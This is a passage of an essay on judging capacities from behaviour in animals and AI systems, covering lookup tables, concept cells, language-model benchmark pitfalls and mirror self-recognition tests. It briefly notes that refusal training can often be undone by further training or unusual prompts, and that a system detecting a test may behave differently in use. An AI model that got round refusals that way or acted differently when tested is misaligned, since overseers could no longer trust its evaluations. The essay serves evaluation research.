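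Behaviourists could also add a size limit to the definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) scores a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each as log₂ *m* ÷ (*mb*), which falls towards zero as the table grows. The table for the five neighbours would score about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁸. Block had already discussed a similar proposal, which requires intelligence to avoid explosive growth in the resources it needs. He replied that adding such a condition concedes the argument, because the amount of storage a system uses is a fact about its insides.

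### Succeeding if it tried

Defining abilities by behaviour has returned in discussions of AI. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something if there are some background conditions, such as a way of wording the question, under which it would reliably succeed whenever it tried.

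A language model may have no intentions, so Harding and Sharadin define trying without them. A model tries to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding them, so a wrong answer can still count as an attempt. They suggest testing for this by checking that the output changes when, and only when, something that matters to the task changes. If a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model that has been told to answer "57" to everything gets the sum right, but its answer would stay the same when 24 replaces 23, so it is not evidence that the model can add.

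Evaluators then discard the outputs that were not attempts and check how often the rest succeed. This could be used to excuse every failure, much like claiming that an animal was not motivated. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by asking evaluators to decide in advance how to test whether the model is trying, and to be cautious when it tries on only a narrow range of questions.

The account works well for some obstacles that mask an ability. If a filter blocks every harmful output before users see it, the model can still produce such outputs, although the model and filter together cannot. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. On this account, that training mostly makes a model try less often, and the model would still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin support this by pointing out that a little further training or an unusual prompt can often undo the refusals.

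They admit that a perfect version of this training would be a problem. If no prompt could ever make the model try, people would probably say it had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried. One possible fix is to say that the model has the ability only if some action practically available to it would amount to doing the task. The case resembles the skylark that would not treat its neighbours differently under any circumstances, and it again suggests that abilities are tied more closely to possible behaviour than pain is.

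Retraining a model is different from changing its background conditions. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model. However, success after very little retraining is indirect evidence about the original model.

In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a man called Kevin seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, but he lacks the general ability because he has only memorised the vases in the test. If he had memorised every Ming vase, however, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By that standard, a complete lookup table of responses to the five neighbours would count as able to recognise them.

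### Thin and thick notions of recognition

A *thin* notion of a capacity requires only the right pattern of behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on training AI models, uses a thin notion when it defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured test conditions. A *thick* notion also requires that the behaviour be produced by a certain kind of process or memory.

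Complete behaviour is sufficient for individual recognition if recognition is the capacity to treat individuals differently across all circumstances, and by that definition the lookup table recognises its neighbours. A thicker definition requires a stored representation of each individual, which complete behaviour does not guarantee. Three agents that respond identically to the five neighbours show what this requirement adds.

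| Agent | What it stores | Effect of altering one stored item |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | A response for every stage of every history, about 10¹⁰⁰ entries | A different response in one history |
| Numbered states | What to do and which state to enter next, for 32 states and 10 stimuli (320 entries) | A different response, or a different next state, for one stimulus in one state |
| Separate records | What each of the five neighbours did last time (5 bits), plus a rule | A different response to one neighbour at the next meeting, whatever the others have done |

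The second agent needs 32 states because there are 2⁵ possible combinations of neighbours that trespassed last time. State 17 might stand for "the first and fourth trespassed", but no part of the number 17 records what the fourth neighbour did. This agent is small enough to run on any computer, so the argument from size does not rule it out.

We can still infer something about an agent's internal state from its behaviour. If two histories call for different treatment of some neighbour later on, an agent that always responds correctly must be in a different state after each. Correct behaviour therefore proves that the agent carries information about every neighbour's last visit, but it doesn't show whether that information is organised by neighbour, as it is in the third agent.

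*Representation in large language models* (2025) says that tests on new cases make lookup tables very implausible for the models it discusses, but are not a definite sign that a system uses representations. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), studies of large language models' internal computations have made it increasingly hard to regard these models as giant lookup tables of the kind Block described.

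### A face and a voice in the hippocampus

Neuroscientists have looked for something like the third agent's records in brains. *An extension of the localist representation theory* recounts a study in which a single neuron in a person's hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired in response to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. The neuron also fired, more weakly, in response to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Researchers call such neurons concept cells.

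In *Cross-modal representation of identity in the primate hippocampus*, Tyree, Metke and Miller (2023) looked for them in marmosets, small monkeys that live in family groups. They implanted electrodes in the hippocampus of four animals and recorded 2,358 neurons over 47 sessions. The marmosets saw photographs and heard calls of 10 to 12 familiar members of their colony. Some trials presented a face or a voice alone. Others paired a face with a voice, either from the same individual or from two different ones, somewhat like the experiment in which horses saw one companion and heard another.

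Of the 1,602 neurons that responded strongly enough to analyse, 148 (9%) were selective for one individual: 52 only for its face, 39 only for its voice and 57 for both. The last 57 are the best candidates for concept cells, because a marmoset's face and call share no obvious feature that a neuron could detect.

That result depends on how strong a neuron's response must be to count. Tyree and colleagues required firing at least two standard deviations above the neuron's baseline, whereas the earlier human studies required five. With the stricter threshold, only 166 neurons qualified, and none was selective for both the face and the voice of one individual. Tyree and colleagues lowered the threshold because marmoset neurons fire more at rest, which makes a large rise harder to achieve. The adjustment is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the marmoset cells may not be strictly equivalent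 to the human ones.

The evidence from larger groups of neurons does not depend on those 57 cells. About 22% of neurons fired differently when the face and voice matched than when they did not. Tyree and colleagues also trained a decoder, a statistical program that uses the neurons' firing to identify the individual the marmoset is seeing and hearing. It worked for all 12 individuals, with an overall accuracy of 84.5%, and did at least five times better than chance when distinguishing all of them. Removing the identity-selective neurons made no significant difference. Information about each individual therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, most of which carry information about several individuals.

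Newer work has looked for identity-coding neurons in more natural settings. *Hippocampal coding of identity, sex, hierarchy, and affiliation* (2025) reports neurons in bats that encoded the same individual across different contexts. How strongly they encoded identity depended on the other bat's sex, rank and social ties, so their activity does not reflect identity alone.

*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,581 neurons from 19 neurosurgical patients and described a code for identity based on facial features. A neuron that responds to features might also respond to a stranger who has them, much as the gull would flee from any man with a mohawk.

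It is also unclear whether brains store anything like one record per individual. *Who is That?* (Perrodin, Kayser and colleagues, 2015) describes a dispute over whether information from different senses converges on a shared representation or the sensory pathways identify individuals by continually influencing one another. If the second view is right, a thick definition that requires a single record would exclude animals, and perhaps people, that can connect faces with voices.

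### Reading out and intervening

A successful decoder proves that information is present, but the brain may not use it. If a marmoset can see any difference between two faces, the signals leaving its eye must differ too, so a good enough decoder could identify the faces from those signals. That would not show that the eye recognises anyone. Similarly, the machine's place in the giant table reflects the whole history so far, so a decoder could work out from it what each of the five neighbours did last, although the machine has no separate record of any of them.

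Information about identity can also appear outside the brain regions usually associated with it. The brain-imaging study *Hearing faces and seeing voices* trained classifiers on people's brain responses to faces, then used them to identify the same individuals from responses to their voices, and vice versa. This worked in several areas, including one outside the usual regions, in the left prefrontal cortex. That area may help people recognise others, or it may receive the result after other areas have recognised them.

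Researchers can separate these possibilities by intervening. Suppose they silence the neurons that respond to one marmoset's face and voice. If the subject can then no longer distinguish that marmoset from others by sight or by sound, but can still distinguish the rest, its brain was probably using those neurons to recognise that individual. Researchers could also activate the neurons while a different marmoset calls, and see whether the subject treats the caller as the first one. Removing neurons from the data, as Tyree and colleagues did, tests only which neurons the decoder relies on. The same reasoning underlies interventions on language models that seem to recognise their own writing.

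A failed intervention is harder to interpret. If many neurons together encode identity, silencing a few might change nothing even though the brain normally uses them. A successful intervention can also mislead, for instance if silencing the neurons makes the animal drowsy. Researchers therefore need to show that other abilities remain intact.

Each of these experiments ends by observing what the animal does. Without that observation, a neuron that fires for one marmoset's face and voice could stand for that individual, for "the one that steals food" or for some other description that fits only one member of the colony. In the experiment by Tyree and colleagues, no task required the marmosets to use anyone's identity. The marmosets did move their eyes more when face and voice did not match, which suggests that they noticed. But Tyree and colleagues write that whether the cells are really concept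 cells depends on their role in memory, and that the experiments needed to settle this have not yet been done.

Putnam's imaginary decoder had the same dependence, since the scientists had to check it on people whose thoughts they could find out in other ways before they could apply it to people whose behaviour revealed nothing. Biologists could try this with razorbills. They would first look for brain activity that enables fathers to respond selectively to their own chick's call, and confirm by intervention that the fathers use it. If the same activity also distinguished the chick's call in mothers, who respond to all chicks alike, that would be good evidence that the mothers recognise their chicks but do not act on this recognition.

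## Judging AI systems by what they do

Researchers can copy an AI system, rerun it and read every number inside it, which they can't do with an animal. But most claims about the capacities of these systems still rest on behavioural tests, many of which psychologists and teachers wrote for people. Researchers usually test large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text and are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

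A model can fail because of something in the test, as dogs did, or pass in a way the testers didn't expect, as Clever Hans did. Models also change much faster than animals. Most of the experiments here used models from 2024 or 2025, which developers have since replaced, so the results are better evidence of how tests go wrong than of what AI can do now.

### Failures caused by the test

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in only one direction. Researchers often suspect that a model with a good score lacks the competence being tested, but rarely that a model with a bad score has it. Millière and Rathkopf call this *anthropocentric bias*, the habit of judging models by human standards without a good reason. One type, *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that a model lacks a capacity whenever it fails a test,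 even though something else may have caused the failure. The other, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that a model lacks a capacity if it succeeds in a different way from humans.

A model can fail a task because of how the task is worded. In one experiment, Hu and Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked the models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English, and they compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. The models often did better on the second test. Judging sentences on request is a separate skill, which a model may lack even if it keeps track of grammar.

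Another obstacle is that models receive text as tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, so "100" may arrive as a single symbol. Voudouris and colleagues explain that this made sums such as 100100100 + 999999 difficult, and they cite work from 2024 in which models did much better once researchers reduced this tokenization problem.

Comparisons with people can also be unequal. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

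A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Many models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, and can fail the same problems if they have to answer at once. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal calculation instead of writing out steps. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".

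The most convincing case of hidden competence comes from small networks that learned clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). They first memorised answers and later developed a general method, but for a while they still got new sums wrong because the memorised answers interfered. Researchers found the method by examining the networks' internal workings, so the evidence of competence did not depend on explaining away the mistakes.

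Usually the evidence is less direct. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of a set of analogy tests, including puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar puzzles with the alphabet scrambled or replaced with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which models of that time did badly without a tool such as a programming language.

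That reply meets the standard applied to the dogs. Researchers can measure a model's counting separately, and if the reply is right, a model with a counting tool will solve the puzzles. But the reply also limits the original claim, because people did the counting and the analogy together.

### Probabilities instead of answers

A *base model* has learned only to continue text, and may respond to a question by writing another question. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model can fail a test because it cannot answer in the required form, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different endings. Their example is the false-belief test, which psychologists developed for children. In the story, a boy called Maxi and his mother leave chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he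 is out. To pass, a child must say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on 12 such stories, each in 16 versions. The main character misses the move in half the versions and sees it in the other half. Some versions end with what the character "thinks" ("thinks the book is in the ...") and others with an action ("goes to get the book from the ..."). The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the starting place and the final place, and counted the more probable one as its answer.

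The table, calculated from their results for two OLMo 2 base models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters, gives the share of stories in which each model chose the starting place. The last column is *d*′, which here measures how well the model told the two kinds of story apart.

| Model and wording | Character missed the move (starting place correct) | Character saw the move (starting place wrong) | *d*′ |
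|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 0.6 |
| 13 billion, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 32 billion, "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 1.7 |
| 32 billion, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 1.6 |

A researcher who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would score the smaller model at 94%, well above the 83% that people scored on false-belief stories. But the model chose the starting place almost as often when the character had watched the move. In the larger model, the word "thinks" made the starting place a more likely answer in both kinds of story but hardly changed how well the model distinguished them, which in terms of the threshold model is a change in the threshold rather than the ability.

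Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people tend to write "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, so models learn to associate the phrase with a contrast to the facts. To test this in a smaller OLMo 2 model, they isolated the difference in internal activity between the "thinks" and "goes to get" wordings, then added it while the model processed "goes to get" stories. The model then did better when the character had a false belief and worse when the character had a true one.

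The probabilities therefore suggest that these base models do track what a character has seen, though much less reliably than 94% implies. Researchers would need to test the same models on the same stories in question form to prove that the answer format had been hiding this ability.

### Right answers by other routes

Mitchell discusses the opposite error in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Developers usually report a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. If those questions were in the model's training data, it may have memorised the answers. Unlike a wild bird, a model trained on much of the internet could easily have seen the test beforehand. Kouwenhoven and colleagues could rule this out for OLMo 2 because its developers publish the training data.

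Even a new question may resemble old ones closely enough for a model to piece together an answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this *approximate retrieval*. A model can also take a shortcut by using a feature that happens to go with the right answer. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of image-recognition networks that sometimes named objects more accurately than people did, but failed when researchers made changes to the images that were too small for a person to notice. The networks had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture.

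Mitchell's group tested whether AI models use shortcuts to solve a set of puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The group asked people and three models to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. One of the models was OpenAI's o3, which had scored 87.5% on a related, harder set. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models' rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them but missed the concept behind the puzzle.

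A wrong explanation does not prove that the solver used a wrong rule. Chomsky warned that speakers may misdescribe the grammar they follow, and the same could be true of a model. Asking for the rule still adds useful evidence, because researchers can then write new puzzles on which the stated rule and the intended one give different answers.

### Questions that work only for people

Teachers trust exams that cover only a tiny fraction of a subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain this by the limited number of ways in which people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly. Someone who defines a haiku correctly can therefore probably recognise and write one too.

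They express this formally. Let *X* be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* labels each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of texts, *S*, for which:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

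A correct response to the keystone is therefore sufficient evidence of understanding in a person. This may not be true of language models, which could have interpretations outside *F*ₕ. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake façades of Potemkin villages, if it gets the keystone right but has the wrong interpretation. They state that keystones are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. A weaker condition is enough, namely that no wrong interpretation available to a model agrees with *f*\* on all of *S*.

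Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined. For classification, the reported error rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 1.

| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
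|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example or a non-example | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. To measure such inconsistency, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. Models of similar age can therefore differ greatly, so a result for one is weak evidence about another.

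A second experiment used questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked that answer wrong. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also mark its own wrong answers correct. But some of the disagreements may have been slips, which people make too.

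The main weakness is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples, not from a measured human error rate, that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium without being able to find one, which suggests that a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding, and report that the models' performance on further questions improved only modestly.

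### Predicting human choices

Some researchers have gone further and concluded from matching behaviour that a model works as people do. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training an existing language model on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what people do in many of these experiments, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

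*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring similar mechanisms from similar performance the *ascription fallacy*. Their framework, LAPITHS, includes an attempt to match Centaur's results with other systems. They used a task in which a player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, whose chances of providing treasure slowly change. If an unusual flight leads to treasure, a player who merely repeats rewarded choices will take the same rocket again, while a player who plans may switch to the other rocket because it is more likely to return to that planet.

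Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose models information about the task's rewards, without training them on Centaur's data. They scored each model by the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better. The last column converts each score into a typical value of *p*.

| Predictor | Average score | Typical probability of the human choice |
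|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| The five models | 0.54 to 0.58 | 56% to 58% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, from which Binz and colleagues built Centaur | 0.63 | 53% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

This is close to a match, but four of the five models did significantly worse than Centaur, and Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Centaur's developers read them directly from the model. A more serious problem is that the models may have had information that no player had when choosing. People learn about a reward only after they have chosen, and when Da Pelo and colleagues removed information about the current trial's reward, the scores of the two models they retested worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as guessing.

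The comparison also resembles the argument from the virtual jay, but anyone could read the jay's program and see that it did not represent what other birds knew, and the five models are harder to inspect. Calling them non-cognitive assumes part of what is in dispute, and someone who thinks language models have cognitive capacities could accept every number in the table.

Da Pelo and colleagues support their position with a separate score for how closely a system's structure matches theories of human cognition. Centaur scores 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure. It loses marks for not updating itself after each reward, having no explicit procedure for planning, and lacking the limits of human working memory.

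Marking a system down for remembering too much can be mechanistic chauvinism, depending on the claim being tested. Human memory limits matter if Centaur is supposed to explain how *people* make decisions, but they are irrelevant to whether it can plan, just as the way birds fly is irrelevant to whether an aeroplane can. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the study of models has to begin with human capacities, since these are the clearest examples available, but they deny that a system needs human mechanisms to have a capacity.

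### A test from animal research

In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) propose five principles from animal research for testing models and apply them to a single ability.

| Principle | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| Design controls as if trying to refute the claim | Chimpanzees chose the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but had learned 17 separate rules instead of a general one |
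| Vary the stimuli | Researchers used seven sets of images to check that macaques were responding to number and not to the size or total area of the shapes |
| Study how the subject fails | The pattern of mistakes can help to predict other failures |
| Separate behaviour from mechanism | Meerkats give young pups injured prey, which researchers call "functional" teaching because the adults may not represent what the pups know |
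| Adapt the test to the subject | An animal may fail because it fears new objects or cannot perceive the stimuli |

The ability was transitive inference, which means working out that A is greater than C from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C". Researchers have tested it in animals from rats to wasps. A social animal could use it to estimate its rank, for instance by avoiding a stranger that has beaten one of the animal's stronger companions.

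Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In the first experiment, each prompt listed six comparisons that put seven items in order, and the model had to compare every possible pair. Some prompts used the words "bigger than" and others used the symbol ">". The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of characters.

The second experiment used a method common in animal research. GPT-4o was shown two words at a time, chose one, and was told whether it was correct. Seven words had a hidden order from A to G, and the earlier word in a pair was always correct, so A was correct when paired with B, B when paired with C, and so on. GPT-4o learned each of these six pairs within three to five trials. It then had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. Each of these had been correct in one pair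 and wrong in another, so the model could not succeed just by choosing a word that had always been right.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short question about three or four items | 100% |
| Animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Learning from feedback, with no stated order | 40% (guessing would give 50%) |

In the first experiment, GPT-4o also did better on items that were further apart in the order, as people, pigeons and macaques do. Under the fourth principle, this similarity is not sufficient evidence of a shared mechanism. Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had no generalisable ability to make transitive inferences.

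The results show that a perfect score on the short questions was a poor guide to performance on the harder versions. They are less conclusive about the ability itself. The reversed list required GPT-4o to accept that a small animal is bigger than a large one, so its knowledge of animals may have interfered with its reasoning. In the feedback task, the model was not told that the words had an order. Choosing B over F is a reasonable guess but does not follow logically from the six pairs, so a model that could reason well from stated comparisons might not have chosen B. Rane and colleagues' own fifth principle suggests a further test, in which the model is told that the words have an order but still has to learn that order from feedback.

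Passing the feedback task would not have been conclusive either. Rane and colleagues note that some theories attribute animals' success on such tasks to reward and association rather than reasoning.

Mitchell recommends similar principles and adds that researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in a subject. People read a monkey's bared teeth as a happy smile, although the expression signals terror. Mitchell also stresses that one good control is rarely enough. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group found that infants' choices depended on whether the climbing puppet bounced. The first group replied with new experiments in 2015. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks that such exchanges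 are too rare in research on AI.

### Why a test needs validating again

A test is valid if it measures the capacity it is meant to measure. Psychologists check this partly by comparing scores with other evidence. For example, people's scores on false-belief tests are fairly stable when they retake the test, and correlate with everyday abilities such as detecting lies. This evidence comes from people, and it justifies using the test on another person because that person probably learned to understand beliefs in much the same way.

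The same test, marked the same way, can be strong evidence of a capacity in people but very weak evidence in AI models, because models that lack the capacity may pass much more often than people who lack it. Suppose that 95% of people who understand a concept can define it, compared with 5% of those who do not. A correct definition then multiplies the odds that a person understands the concept by 19. If 95% of models that can use the concept also define it correctly, but so do 90% of those that cannot, a correct definition multiplies the odds that a model can use it by only about 1.06.

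Different subjects may also pass using different abilities. According to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), models can pass a classic theory-of-mind test without mechanisms specific to understanding minds. A test can also depend on unnoticed assumptions that hold for people. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites an argument by Riemer and colleagues that theory-of-mind benchmarks presume a consistency that language models lack. We can usually expect a child who knows where Maxi will look to give compatible answers to related questions. If a model does not, one correct answer from it is much weaker evidence.

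A test sometimes needs to be validated again even for the same species. Rane and colleagues describe pigeons that learned to match pictures. With 24 pictures, the birds memorised associations, but with up to 768 they used a general rule. Validating the larger version would therefore not show that a pass on the smaller one meant the same thing.

Researchers can validate a test for AI by giving it to systems whose capacities they know from other evidence. Burden and colleagues did this with agents they had designed. For language models, researchers can check whether scores predict success on different tasks, and examine the mechanism that produced a correct answer. However, a system that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently in use.

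### Using a system and understanding it

Many decisions do not depend on whether a program understands its task. Suppose a company tests a program on 2,000 randomly chosen invoices and finds 20 errors. It can expect an error rate of about 1% on further invoices of the same kind, and can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 0.6% and 1.5%. It does not need to know whether the program understands invoices or has only learned where each supplier prints the total. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly point out that nobody thought earlier programs that read X-rays understood vision. People expected them only to do well on X-rays like those in the test.

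If a supplier redesigns its invoices, a program that has learned where the total appears may fail, while one that can identify the total from the surrounding text will probably succeed. The company cannot tell from the original 1% error rate which result to expect.

The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo argues that specialised systems should usually be judged by their tasks and more general systems by their abilities. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, think this division often fails in practice. A delivery robot has a narrow job, but it needs general abilities to do that job well because it works in changing surroundings among people and other machines. Meertens and colleagues accept that some tasks are so tightly constrained that evaluators need not consider abilities, but argue that evaluators should not assume this of every specialised system.

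Meertens and colleagues study awareness, which they define without reference to consciousness as a system's ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. They follow Harding and Sharadin in requiring success to be reliable and more than a coincidence. To show that it can navigate, a robot would have to cross various rooms with different lighting and obstacles, not just one room. They therefore recommend several tasks for each ability, adapted to the system under test, much as researchers have adapted string-pulling puzzles to different species. They acknowledge that psychologists still disagree about whether the adapted puzzles measure the same ability in every species, so each new version of a task raises the problem of validation again.

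Their approach suits systems whose working conditions will change. But an ability in this sense is still a pattern of success, so it fits the thin notion of a capacity. It supports predictions about conditions similar to those in the tests. Predicting behaviour in very different conditions requires some idea of what produces the success, such as whether a robot builds a map or follows the walls.

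Evidence that a system has an ability also can't replace measuring how well it does its job. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment on a swarm of box-handling robots. The researchers varied the precision of the robots' information about where the boxes were, and whether the robots could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The swarm with the most information of both kinds was not the most efficient.

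## Whether language models recognise themselves and their partners

Researchers have asked whether a language model can recognise its own writing. Biologists have argued for half a century about self-recognition in animals, mostly over one behavioural test.

### A mark seen in a mirror

Gordon Gallup let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, then anaesthetised them and painted one eyebrow ridge and the tip of the opposite ear with red dye. According to Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*, the chimpanzees could not feel or smell the dye, but they reached for the marks when they saw their reflections. *Chimpanzees: self-recognition* (Gallup, 1970) reported that monkeys did not appear able to do this. Researchers score the test by comparing how often an animal touches the marked places with and without a mirror (Heyes, 1995).

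Gallup called the result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form". A pass suggests that the animal connects the reflection with its own body, but this may not require a concept of itself. The animal might only have noticed that the image moves exactly when it does.

An animal may also fail the mirror test for reasons other than a lack of self-recognition. De Waal (2019) writes in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that some animals may not care about paint on their bodies, may avoid looking at what seems to be another animal, or may rely mainly on smell. Capuchin monkeys lack mirror self-recognition by the usual standard, yet females made about 38 times more eye contact with their own reflection than with a strange monkey. De Waal therefore thinks self-awareness comes in degrees, which a pass-or-fail result cannot capture.

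The cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish, has the most disputed pass on the mark test. In 2019 a team led by Masanori Kohda injected a coloured mark under the skin of the fish's throat. Marked fish scraped their throats on a surface only when they had a mirror. The team's paper, *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, argues that a wrasse that thought it saw a parasite on another fish would bite at the mirror instead.

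De Waal was not convinced, because scraping is a fixed habit in many fish, whereas dolphins have done things at a mirror that nobody saw them do elsewhere. The injection may also have irritated the skin. Colourless injections did not cause scraping, so irritation alone was not enough, but the fish may have scraped only when they both felt something and saw a mark. Rhesus monkeys ignore marks they can only see, yet monkeys with head implants have used a mirror to groom around the implants.

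Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, repeated the test on 14 new fish. All 14 scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark, again only when they had a mirror. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, answered the objection about irritation more directly by marking a photograph instead of the fish. They showed eight fish a photograph of themselves with a brown spot on the throat, and six scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of themselves or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three scraped only once.

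A photograph does not move, so the fish could not have been matching its movements with their own. After passing the mirror test, they attacked a photograph of themselves about once in five minutes and a photograph of a stranger about 20 times. They seemed to rely on the face, because they attacked their own face on a stranger's body about twice and a stranger's face on their own body 19 times. In another experiment they also attacked a familiar neighbour's face more than their own, but they may have become even more used to their own reflection than to the neighbour. Familiarity cannot explain why a fish would scrape its own throat after seeing a marked photograph, so the marked photographs are better evidence.

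### One whale, one pass

Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed recordings of four whales made at the New York Aquarium in 2001. A beluga cannot touch a mark on its head, so to pass the mark test it had to turn the marked area towards the mirror. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, note that dolphin researchers disagree about which such movements should count.

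Two of the belugas rarely approached the mirror. The other two, Natasha and her daughter Maris, bit their own bubbles, rolled and opened their mouths in front of it. Before the mark tests, Mildener and colleagues counted 35 such self-directed actions by Natasha at the mirror and 4 at a transparent panel. The counts for Maris were 68 and 0. But Maris spent about an hour and a half at the mirror and less than three minutes at the panel, so at the same rate she would have performed only about two of these actions there.

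Maris passed none of her 15 mark tests. Natasha passed one of her 13 analysable tests, in which she had a mark behind her right ear. She turned that area towards the mirror for 85% of her time there, compared with 35% before the trainers marked her. She never turned the treated area towards the mirror in 17 control tests with an invisible mark. These controls are weak evidence that she was responding to the visible mark, because she also failed to turn the marked area towards the mirror in 12 of the 13 tests with a visible mark. If her one pass had been equally likely in any of the 30 tests, it would have had a 43% chance of falling among those 13. Mildener and colleagues point out that some chimpanzees also lose interest after their first mark test. That could explain Natasha's later failures, but the positive evidence from the mark tests comes from a single session.

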